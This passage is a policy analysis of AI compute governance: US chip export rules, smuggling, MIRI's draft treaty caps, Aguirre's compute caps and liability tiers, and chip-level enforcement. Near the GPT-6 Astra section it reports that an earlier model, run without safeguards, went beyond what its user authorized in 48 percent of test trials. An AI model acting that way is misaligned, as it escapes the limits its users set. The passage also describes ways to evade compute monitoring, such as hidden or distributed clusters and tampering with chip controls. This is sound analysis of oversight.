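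The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere if the supplier knows the center will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies if a data center starts serving such customers later.

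"Significant" means a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). One H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold is equivalent to about 758 H100s. At 40 percent of their rated speed, which is typical of large training runs, these chips would take 39 days to perform 10^24 FLOP and more than ten years to perform 10^26. The limit should therefore prevent frontier training while allowing smaller projects.

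Data centers that share work through a network count as one, but a developer could still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected centers. That arrangement would be useless for one big training run but would work for inference, since each center can hold its own copy of the model and serve its own users. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to do roughly this, training at home and running models overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

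Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until February 17, 2027 to get a license or stop serving them. Recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt. The rule also adds a license requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Companies with an American parent can still import chips into those five countries without a license if the exporter reports the sale.

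The Bureau of Industry and Security has to enforce the rule but did not write it. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations says they had never seen this happen before. *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures.

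### Smuggling

Chips are small and valuable, and a buyer in a third country can resell them. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers took about 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024. The estimate ranges from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, which shows how little anyone knows about where chips go after the first sale.

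AIAIAI.FYI reports a larger estimate from SemiAnalysis, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, and servers and cooling can roughly double that, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million H100s. If one developer had them all in one place, they could perform 10^26 FLOP in under three days. But many companies own the chips, and the total may include some shipped before BIS restricted them.

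The penalties are tougher than those in most AI laws. Compute Law Blog puts the maximum civil fine at $374,474 per violation, but the government can instead charge twice the value of the transaction. A company that illegally sold $100 million of chips could owe $200 million. People who break the rules deliberately can go to prison for up to 20 years. BIS can also bar a company from receiving American exports, which could hurt a cloud company that depends on Nvidia chips more than any fine.

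All this depends on catching violators. BIS expects exporters and data centers to find out who their customers are and who owns them, but a customer can hide its owner behind a shell company with a plausible address in Singapore. An exporter also needs a license for remote access only if it has "knowledge" of the forbidden use, which in export law includes awareness that the use is highly probable, and proving what a company was aware of is much harder than counting chips.

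### Have the controls slowed China down?

American developers have far more compute than Chinese ones. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power of the AI supercomputers in its dataset, and China 15 percent. This gap is weak evidence of the controls' effect. The dataset covers only a fraction of the world's AI supercomputers, and American companies would probably lead even without controls because they spend much more.

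Chinese developers' statements to reporters are more useful. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The Business Times reports in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Moonshot, another leading Chinese lab, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses overseas Nvidia chips entirely. This forecast comes from unnamed sources and assumes a total loss of access, while the new rule allows some access without a license and more with one. Still, Moonshot would have no reason to expect such a delay if it could easily switch to Chinese chips.

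So far the delay has not kept Chinese developers far behind. Their best models are some months behind the best American ones, and they lead among models whose weights anyone can download. The remote-access rule is too recent to have affected this. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or canceled since the rule came out, but that figure measures lost sales, and some of those customers will find other chips.

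Critics argue that the controls will eventually defeat themselves by creating a market for Chinese chips. In the first round of public comments, a member of Congress sent BIS a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent. Huang has an interest in selling more chips to China, but a fall of that size would give Chinese chip designers a lot of money and experience.

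The equipment controls are supposed to prevent China from building its own supply of AI chips, and they seem to have worked for a while. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 of them that year. The middle estimate for the number smuggled into China in 2024 is 70 percent of that. China's government discouraged companies from buying H20 chips after the United States allowed sales again. It evidently wants a domestic industry whether or not American chips are available, so Huawei would keep making AI chips even if the United States lifted the controls.

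The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers by months, and would have slowed them more without the H800, smuggling and rented chips. They have probably also sped up Chinese chipmaking, which will matter more the longer the controls last. A delay of a few years could still be valuable to someone who expects the most dangerous systems soon, but much less so to someone who thinks the competition will last for decades.

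### A limit on some countries and not others

Export controls restrict who may have chips, but not what an American developer may do with them. A company in Texas can buy a million GPUs and train a model of any size. The controls may therefore widen an American lead without reducing the compute used in the world's largest training run. A wider lead does little to reduce the risk that AI escapes human control, unless the leading developer uses the extra time to be careful.

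The controls test whether a government can physically restrict compute, as a universal cap would require. The results are mixed. BIS can change what Nvidia sells within weeks, because a few companies design and make nearly all the best chips. It has much less control over chips that have already left the factory.

Export controls meant to slow a rival succeed if they keep out most of the chips, but a cap meant to prevent a catastrophe could fail because of a single hidden cluster, even a fairly small one. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 2,000 H100s could reach the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days. Smugglers may have taken more than 50 times that many chips into China in 2024. Some proposals would therefore track every advanced chip under a treaty or build controls into the chips themselves.

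A universal cap would also change the American government's incentives as enforcer. The government has wanted to limit Chinese AI, and the main cost to American companies has been lost sales. Even so, the government withdrew one major rule under pressure from industry and allies, and then agreed to take a share of the revenue from sales it had blocked. Under a universal cap, it would have to inspect its own country's leading developers and stop projects that might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars to them. China might be more willing to obey a limit that also bound the United States, but it would want to send inspectors to American data centers.

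## A fixed ceiling on training: the MIRI draft agreement

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes halting the development of more capable general-purpose AI until it is safe to continue, possibly for decades. The draft defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Under the treaty, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside data centers in each other's countries.

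### The four limits

| What the draft limits | Limit | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | 10^22 FLOP | The developer needs approval and accepts monitoring |
| Training a new model | 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of a finished model, including any older than the agreement | 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
| Chips outside monitored sites | 16 H100-equivalents per cluster | The owner must put the chips under monitoring |

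A model with 1 billion parameters reaches 10^22 FLOP after about 1.7 trillion training tokens, and one with 10 billion parameters reaches 10^24 after about 17 trillion. A training run of 10^24 FLOP costs around $1 million. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 38 times that much compute.

People could keep using Llama and other existing models, since nobody could recall every copy of those already released, but they could not improve them much. The draft's cap of 10^23 FLOP would allow about 41 billion more tokens of training for Llama 3.1 405B, a quarter of one percent of its original training. The cap applies to each run, so negotiators would have to decide whether several smaller runs on one model count together toward it.

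The chip limit restricts how fast an unmonitored cluster could reach the FLOP limits. Scher and colleagues assume that a violator would use fast 8-bit arithmetic at half its rated speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. Each H100 would then do about 10^15 operations per second, and sixteen would do 1.6 × 10^16. They would need 7.3 days to reach the lower limit of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the ban at 10^24. At 40 percent of the 16-bit speed, the times are 18 days and five years. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the chip limit would affect well-funded university labs but not hobbyists.

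Before MIRI, Miotti, of the AI company Conjecture, proposed a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in the 2023 draft treaty, with regulation starting at 10^21. The treaty would have banned possessing and using models above the ceiling as well as developing them, so OpenAI's GPT-4, which took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, would have become illegal. Between the two thresholds, developers would have had to show that they followed safeguards such as outside audits. Governments would have met in Geneva at least once a year to review the ban, and Miotti expected them to lower the thresholds as methods improved. But the treaty left the creation of an enforcement agency to later talks and relied on governments to report their own large stocks of chips.

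MIRI's draft is much more specific about who decides. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, acts by consensus, and each member can veto the decisions of a technical agency. In an emergency, the agency's head can act alone to change the thresholds for up to 30 days. Before a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must open its code and data to the agency, and inspectors from both countries must approve the run in writing at the site. Either country could therefore block the other's medium-sized training runs purely out of rivalry.

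The agency may grant exemptions even above 10^24 FLOP, for example for self-driving cars. The draft treats any other training over the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. The EU's AI Act also presumes danger above a compute threshold, but it lets developers contest that presumption, while the MIRI draft sets out no procedure for doing so.

### Why the line is below existing models

The draft bans training runs that use more than about a third of the compute DeepSeek used for its V3 model in 2024. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) does not believe that models of that size are dangerous, but it argues that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take. It compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard.

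Developers can forecast a model's loss much better than its abilities, and even the loss forecasts assume fixed methods and data, which were both improving quickly when MIRI wrote the draft. The best models of 2025 already seemed close to some worrying abilities, including doing AI research. MIRI also expected the agreement to take one or two years to come into force, and better methods would make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP more capable in that time.

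The fog argument is persuasive if the driver knows there is a cliff. Scher and colleagues cite surveys in which many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 percent. Those experts think the road is probably safe, but a 10 percent chance of a fatal drop is still an excellent reason to brake. How long to stay stopped is a harder question because it depends on what the passengers lose by waiting, which the analogy leaves out.

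The 10^24 limit is not known to be safe either. MIRI calls it a gamble that nobody could build superintelligence with that much compute and the methods available when the agreement starts. MIRI prefers a low limit because negotiators can raise one that turns out to be too strict, but they may be unable to contain a model that a loose limit allowed. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for setting a limit below what countries already have, since it made the United States and other powers scrap dozens of large warships.

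### Finding the chips and checking their use

Inspectors would start with the largest clusters, which hold most of the chips and are hardest to hide. They would bring every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. But the treaty text requires a complete register within 120 days, which is too soon for the smallest clusters if the two-year estimate is right.

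A site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city, and satellites can see its substations and waste heat. Inspectors would also visit aluminum smelters and desalination plants, which use similar amounts of power, in case someone had converted one into a data center. To find smaller clusters, governments would use sales records, interviews with people such as cooling technicians, and tips from whistleblowers, who could get asylum abroad. The MIRI draft says that finding clusters of 1,000 chips might or might not be feasible, and that finding clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. Owners would keep ownership of their chips, but some would have to move them to a monitored data center and use them remotely.

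Inspectors would then track every new chip from the factory to a registered site. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. Taiwan's status makes it hard for the island to sign treaties, so Scher and colleagues suggest that it accept inspections under a separate arrangement, as it already does for nuclear material. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

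Chip sales between members would be approved by default. That would reverse American policy toward China, since Chinese companies could buy the best chips as long as inspectors watched them. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both governments, because a country could otherwise build factories, leave the agreement and produce chips for years.

Next, inspectors have to check that known chips are only running existing models. They could install cameras, measure power use, and rerun some of an operator's declared work to see whether the results match. They could also slow the connections between chips, since training requires much faster links than inference. The speed limit would have to be far tighter than the one in the 2022 US export rule, because DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that Nvidia had slowed to comply with that rule. If inspectors could not tell what a group of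 chips was doing, the operator would have to turn the chips off. Monitoring devices built into chips could eventually replace some inspectors, but secure versions might take two to five years to develop.

A government that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection. The host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and each country could face up to 20 such inspections a year. But the Executive Council would have to approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. This is a serious gap in a treaty between two governments that do not trust each other, although a veto would look very suspicious and each country would still have its own spies and satellites.

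### Banned research and approved methods

Developers could get around a cap on compute by finding methods that need less of it. The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, and better AI chips and ways to make them. Officials would allow some of this research under monitoring and prohibit the rest. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research, or let anyone in their territory do it. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modeling, would stay legal.

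In the United States, a ban on publishing could conflict with the constitutional right to free speech. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone creates it. A 1979 case might have tested whether that is constitutional, but the government dropped it.

Chip inspections alone would catch only a minority of forbidden research. MIRI reports that about two-thirds of innovations in AI methods from the past few years needed less than 10^22 FLOP of experiments, and a similar share needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide. Governments would therefore have to watch people too. Officials could interview researchers, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in companies that used to develop AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. In a follow-up post, Scher guesses that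 keeping the 500 best researchers away from the work would cut the pace of progress to about a third.

The draft adds a list of approved methods to stop people from using methods they discover in secret. At first the list would contain all the major methods known before the agreement. Anyone planning a training run above 10^22 FLOP would have to show inspectors the code, and software could probably check whether every technique was on the list. An unlisted technique would be evidence of illegal research. A secret team could still test ideas in small experiments, but it could not use monitored chips to find out whether they worked at a larger scale. Many ideas that look good in small models fail in big ones.

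The research rules are the least finished part of the proposal. MIRI admitted in November 2025 that it had no good working definition of restricted research and had not settled on a way to verify the ban. It also assumed that humans still did most AI research and warned that verification would be harder if that changed. AI now does a growing share of the research at leading developers. This makes the ban harder to verify because auditors can interview 500 people but not every copy of a model running on a hidden computer.

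### Countries that stay out or cheat

Members would not sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to a country that refused to join. MIRI argues that this would keep most outsiders from training frontier models, because the supply chain would be hard to reproduce and old chips would gradually wear out. Members would get access to shared computing for approved uses, and poorer countries would get help with the cost of inspections. Outsiders could face import bans on their AI services, then sanctions and visa bans.

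If those measures failed, members could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb the data center. The draft calls these "protective actions" and treats them as a last resort except in emergencies. The attacker would have to say publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and other members would promise not to retaliate. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up its large clusters and chipmaking equipment, and it could still face an attack if it later pursued superintelligence.

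Seizing or destroying the chips, unlike a fine, also removes what the violator stood to gain. The draft leaves each country to set penalties strong enough to deter individuals from breaking the research ban.

The threat of force would work best against weak countries, because nobody could bomb a data center in the United States or China without risking a nuclear war. The history of nuclear weapons is also discouraging. Scher and colleagues cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model and credit it with limiting the number of nuclear states, but they note that India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside it and that North Korea left it. By their own reasoning, an agreement on superintelligence would have to prevent even one such failure.

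### Objections and replies

Scher and colleagues concede that a halt would mean giving up benefits, but say narrow medical and scientific systems could continue. Whether that is enough depends on how long the halt lasts. If AI would otherwise halve the death rate, the earlier cost-benefit arithmetic implies that a 20-year halt would be justified only if it removed the whole 10 percent risk of extinction that the drafters cite. Counting future generations, which this arithmetic leaves out, would strengthen the case for a halt, but a halt of several decades is much harder to justify than one of several years.

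Another objection is that governments could abuse the power to track chips, watch training runs and interview researchers. The drafters accept this risk but reply that the alternative is worse, since superintelligence might give one to ten people control of the most powerful technology in history. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control as safeguards. The reply is a good one for people who expect superintelligence soon, but others would see new surveillance with little benefit. Governments also often keep emergency powers longer than they need them.

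The agreement would also end the United States' lead in AI, which the drafters list as a disadvantage. They doubt that the lead offers much protection, because they estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up within around six months if the United States paused alone. If nobody can control superintelligence, the United States gains nothing by building it first. An American official who thinks the United States probably could control it would place a much higher value on keeping the lead.

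The most worrying objection is that secret projects could evade the limit. MIRI's Aaron Scher guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. If one group collected 10,000 of them and ran them at the speed assumed earlier, it would pass the 10^24 limit in little more than a day and reach 10^26 FLOP in about four months. With 500,000, it would reach 10^26 in just over two days. Scher answers that the number would shrink as chips broke, and that a secret project would need researchers, any of whom might report it. The hidden chips would probably also belong to many owners. But Scher says it is hard to know in advance whether the number of hidden chips would be low enough, and the case for the agreement depends on that.

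Finally, neither the American nor the Chinese government is ready to sign anything like this. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) replies that political will often appears suddenly, such as after a crisis or a near miss. It proposes starting with a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, followed by secure communication between officials, advance notice of large training runs, and joint tests of inspection methods. These steps would be useful even if the full agreement never came. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) quotes Senator Bernie Sanders as saying in April that Congress had held "no serious discussion" of the existential threat from AI. It also quotes Anthropic as saying in June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, though that falls far short of an open-ended ban.

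### What changed in 2026

In April 2026, MIRI closed a loophole in the chip limit by adding a limit on memory. Previously, a cheat could have spread one training run over thousands of small sites, each below 16 H100-equivalents in speed. About 50 of Nvidia's older A100 chips fit under that limit, and they hold far more memory than 16 H100s, which makes it easier to train a large model. A cluster now also counts as large if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s, so only 16 A100s with 80 gigabytes each would fit. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), such a scheme now costs nearly twice as much and needs five times as many sites.

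The FLOP thresholds have not changed. MIRI restated them in its May summary, and its technical team's list of posts up to September 2026 includes no announcement of new ones. Scher and colleagues still describe the plan as technically sufficient "if implemented today" in the version they published in conference proceedings in July 2026.

That confidence seems inconsistent with some of MIRI's other work. The draft assumes that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates the recent rate at 16- to 60-fold. At that rate, 10^24 FLOP would be a much looser limit by the time any treaty took effect. MIRI has always said it isn't committed to these particular numbers, and the agreement would let officials lower them. But a lower FLOP limit would also require a lower chip limit, and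 the drafters already doubt that inspectors could reliably find clusters of 16 chips.

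## A ceiling combined with strict liability

A high ceiling is easier to police than a low one, because only very large clusters can reach it, but it leaves more of the dangerous systems legal. Anthony Aguirre accepts this trade-off in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) and would make developers strictly liable for the most dangerous systems below the ceiling. He is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. His plan is meant to prevent superintelligence outright and to discourage companies from building artificial general intelligence (AGI) until they can control it. He defines AGI as a system that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once.

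### Limits on total compute and on speed

In *Keep the Future Human*'s chapter *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre proposes two caps, each with a reporting line a hundred times lower:

| | Total compute (FLOP) | Operating speed (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer must report | 10^25 | 10^18 |
| Ban | 10^27 | 10^20 |

An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at its rated 16-bit speed, so reaching 10^20 FLOP/s takes about 100,000 H100s. At that speed, they would reach 10^27 FLOP in 10 million seconds, or about 116 days. A thousand H100s would reach the reporting threshold of 10^25 FLOP in the same time.

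Without the speed cap, a developer could keep a model just under the training limit and then run it on an enormous number of chips. The cap is generous. By the inference formula in the first section, a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B running at 10^20 FLOP/s would produce about 120 million tokens a second, roughly as much as 100 million people could type. Limits on memory speed make real systems slower.

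A company with very many users might still need more than 100,000 chips to serve them. Aguirre measures speed by the compute used for each successive output, so separate conversations would presumably count as separate systems, while a large team of AI agents working on one task would count as one. An inspector might find it hard to tell which a data center is running.

The law would also have to specify which operations count. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's 8-bit speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second, twice its 16-bit speed, so 50,000 chips would reach the cap if they used 8-bit arithmetic. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, point out that inference performance can improve much more than FLOP/s suggests. A fixed speed cap would therefore tend to loosen as chips improved.

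When Aguirre wrote the essay, no known model had reached the cap of 10^27 FLOP. In July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. By December, the largest listed by Our World in Data, which uses Epoch's estimates, was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, or 94 percent of the cap. About half of the notable models in the database, including many of the newest, have no estimate, so another model may already exceed the cap.

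Developers have enough chips to exceed the cap. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected one site, Colossus 2, to more than double that monthly number by the end of 2026. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a training run there could then reach the cap in under six weeks. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), an online discussion thread, guesses that the training run Anthropic postponed will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which Aguirre's cap would forbid.

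GPT-6 Astra might be over the cap too, depending on what the law counts. The database behind Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* counts the compute used for pre-training and fine-tuning. In *Keep the Future Human*'s *Appendixes*, Aguirre counts much more, including data preparation and the training of any larger model that produced training data for the new one. If OpenAI trained Astra partly on text from an earlier model that had used 10^26 FLOP, the total under his definition would be about 1.04 × 10^27 FLOP. This definition stops a developer from training a huge model, copying its abilities into a small one and reporting only the small one's compute. But it leaves out trial models that a person looked at and discarded, so a developer could train twenty models and keep the best without counting the other nineteen.

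The US government would start by asking companies not to exceed 10^27 FLOP, and could drop the request if other countries refused to do the same. Within about a year, it would register large training runs and make chipmakers add controls to their hardware. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would then create an international agency, which could lower the caps if methods improved or raise them if developers could prove their systems safe. MIRI's ban would start at a thousandth of Aguirre's limit.

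### Strict liability and safe harbors

Below the caps, a developer's legal position would depend on three properties of its system. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions with little human oversight, as a self-driving car does. It has strong generality if it can do a wide range of tasks, including ones its developer did not train it for. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts on the tasks it does best. Aguirre classifies GPT-4 as general but neither autonomous nor expert, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, as expert but narrow.

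A developer whose system had all three properties would face strict liability for any harm it caused. The liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could collect the full amount from any responsible company, and the companies would then have to divide the cost among themselves. American law already imposes strict liability on people who transport explosives or radioactive waste. Aguirre doubts that ordinary negligence law is adequate, because victims would struggle to show who was at fault when nobody fully understands how AI systems work.

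Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or willful misconduct, and the worst cases would be crimes. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* also supports adding criminal penalties to civil ones, on the grounds that damages only move money between parties. But prosecutors generally have to prove that a person had a guilty mind, so criminal law would do little against executives who honestly misjudged the risk. Honest misjudgment seems at least as likely as recklessness to cause a disaster.

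A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability by qualifying for a safe harbor. It would have to show, in a safety case, that its system was weak, narrow or passive (unable to do much without a human), or that it was safe and controllable. A safety case is a structured body of evidence that a government agency or an approved auditor would review. A developer could also qualify just by giving credible estimates that its system was at or below a tenth of the caps, which is 10^26 FLOP and 10^19 FLOP/s. Lawmakers could set these thresholds lower.

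The compute safe harbor now looks like a mistake. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports a statement by Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each. These include models that advanced the frontier. backslashN notes that the figure also covers post-training. With the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, Anthropic could avoid strict liability for some of the most capable systems in the world by filing an estimate. Aguirre's broad counting rule would cover only those that Anthropic had trained on the output of a much larger model.

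In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a version of the liability rules that US states could adopt. It would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes, such as the deaths of 100 people or more than $1 billion in property damage. Cloud companies, universities and businesses that only use a model would be exempt, and developers could not use contracts to pass the cost on to them.

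The model bill mostly avoids the problem with the compute safe harbor. It suggests the same 10^26 FLOP figure but applies it to the developer. A company with even one training run above that amount would be strictly liable for every model it made that could cause a catastrophe, however little compute the model took. A company that kept all its runs below that amount would still escape this liability. The bill has no criminal penalties, although an executive with day-to-day control of a developer could apparently be personally liable.

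Aguirre also wants legislation to spell out when a judge may order a developer to stop training or running a system that endangers the public. The nonprofits that sued five AI companies in November 2026 had no such law, so they relied on a general one about unfair business practices. The institute's bill would let a state's attorney general seek an injunction. But the bill only determines who pays for harm and doesn't forbid anything, so it is hard to see what a judge could stop before a catastrophe.

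### GPT-6 Astra in Aguirre's tiers

The same three properties would determine how strictly a licensing agency treated a system:

| Tier | System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approved safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees bounded risk |
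| 4 | Above either cap | Ban | Ban |

GPT-6 Astra is clearly general, since people use it for tasks as varied as tax forms and circuit boards. It is also expert, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It is autonomous because it can install software, test it and fix the problems it sees on the screen without help. At 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP by the usual count, it falls in tier 3 and is too large for the compute safe harbor.

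OpenAI would therefore have needed a government's approval before it started training Astra. Before release, it would have had to show that people could control the model and shut it down, and that criminals could not easily misuse it. If Astra then damaged a hospital's computers, the hospital could recover its losses without proving that OpenAI had been careless.

The release requirement would be very hard to meet. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what its user had authorized. An earlier model, running without its usual safeguards, did so 48 percent of the time, and Astra never did. That is an improvement, but no finite test can show that the true rate is zero. A model that passes 300 trials without a failure could still fail about 1 percent of the time, which would mean many failures in a product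 with millions of users. If a regulator insisted on a guarantee, tier 3 might be a ban in practice.

OpenAI could try to move down to tier 2 by selling a version that only answered questions. Aguirre anticipates this and counts a system as passive only if it would stay passive after modest modification. Connecting a language model to a web browser is a modest modification, so few of today's leading models would qualify. The tiers are too lenient for some narrow, passive systems. An expert virology system, for example, could help someone make a weapon, and Aguirre says it should probably go in a higher tier than its properties suggest.

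### Building the limits into chips

Aguirre would enforce the caps partly through the chips. To check a chip's location, a station sends it a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip whose reply arrives within 2 milliseconds must be within 300 kilometers of the station. Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem farther away. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that such checks would also help honest owners prove they had not passed their chips on to forbidden buyers.

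Chips could also be designed to exchange data only with chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. Or each chip could be metered and need a new license after a set amount of computation. Suppose each license allows 10^21 FLOP, which an H100 at full speed uses in about 12 days. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need ten licenses per chip to reach 10^27 FLOP, so the authority would have nine chances to refuse a renewal. But a simple meter does not show whether a chip has been training a model or answering customers' questions, so the authority would need other evidence before it refused.

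Proof of training would supply that evidence. Each chip would attach to its results a signed record of how much computation had gone into them. An inspector could then add up the records behind a finished model, back to the random numbers it started from.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) combines such methods in a "Compute Pause Button", a system for halting training above a set amount of compute anywhere in the world. Chip registries, customer checks and export controls would back up the hardware. The paper compares limits built into chips to payroll taxes, which employers withhold before workers receive their wages. Fines are more like collecting back taxes, which works only if the tax office finds the evader and the money is still there.

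Their assessment of the main methods, as of September 2025, was:

| Method | Research still needed | Resistance to tampering | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metered licenses, through a firmware update | Up to a year | Low | Forged licenses |
| Limits on connections | Under a year | Medium | Training spread over many small clusters |
| FLOP caps with proof of training | Several years | High | One large run split into many small ones |
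| Locking models to approved chips | 1 to 5 years | High, with secure hardware | The developer can still misuse the model itself |

The methods that could arrive soonest are the easiest to defeat. Limits on connections between chips have also lost some value, because Google DeepMind researchers have shown how to train large models with about a hundredth of the usual data traffic between them. Proof of training is much stronger, but it requires a sealed, tamper-proof box around each chip and a second processor to monitor everything the chip does. Al Ramiah and colleagues say nobody can deploy this yet.

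Aguirre is more optimistic and says that current chips already have the features needed for a first version. That is probably true of location checks and simple metering. In the talk *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, US Representative Bill Foster said that high-end chips contain the circuitry to prove where they are. He was describing a bill that calls for a study of time-limited licenses but would not require them.

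Similar technology already works in other products. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, cites iPhones, whose hardware blocks unauthorized apps. But a phone thief has one phone and little money, while a government trying to break a chip's security could take hundreds of chips apart in a laboratory. If all the chips shared a flaw, finding it once might unlock every cluster the government owned.

The company that sold the chips would issue the licenses by default, but Aguirre suggests that a license could require signatures from several parties, so that no single government could switch off another country's data centers. Foster has in mind a body controlled by "the trusted democracies of the world". China might agree to Aguirre's version, but it would be unlikely to buy chips that its rivals could turn off under Foster's.

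Chips without any controls are another gap. Aguirre cites a study that found the cost of a given amount of computing performance falling by about 30 percent a year. At that rate, a cluster equal to 100,000 H100s, which cost about $3 billion in 2025, would cost under $100 million in 2035, and ordinary consumer chips might begin to matter. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* discusses a plan that covers consumer hardware. If production approached twice its current level, governments would limit and trade the right to make consumer chips, or have manufacturers redesign them so that nobody could train AI on them.

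### What the caps leave to liability

Aguirre relies on the caps to prevent superintelligence, and on liability to manage everything below them until a licensing agency is ready. He acknowledges that liability "is not the right mechanism for preventing large-scale risk to the public". Its main attraction is that it could be introduced quickly. Developers are already liable for harm they cause, so a legislature could raise the standard without first writing technical rules. By contrast, the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law.

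Liability could also help even where it does not deter anyone from building AI. A developer choosing between two profitable designs has a reason to pick the narrower or more passive one if that brings a safe harbor, and to keep the records needed to claim it. This may be the best argument for Aguirre's tiers, because it depends only on developers wanting less legal trouble.

Aguirre also hopes that companies will decide not to build AGI until they can make it safe. But as the earlier arithmetic showed, a company that expects a large enough payoff may accept the liability and go ahead.

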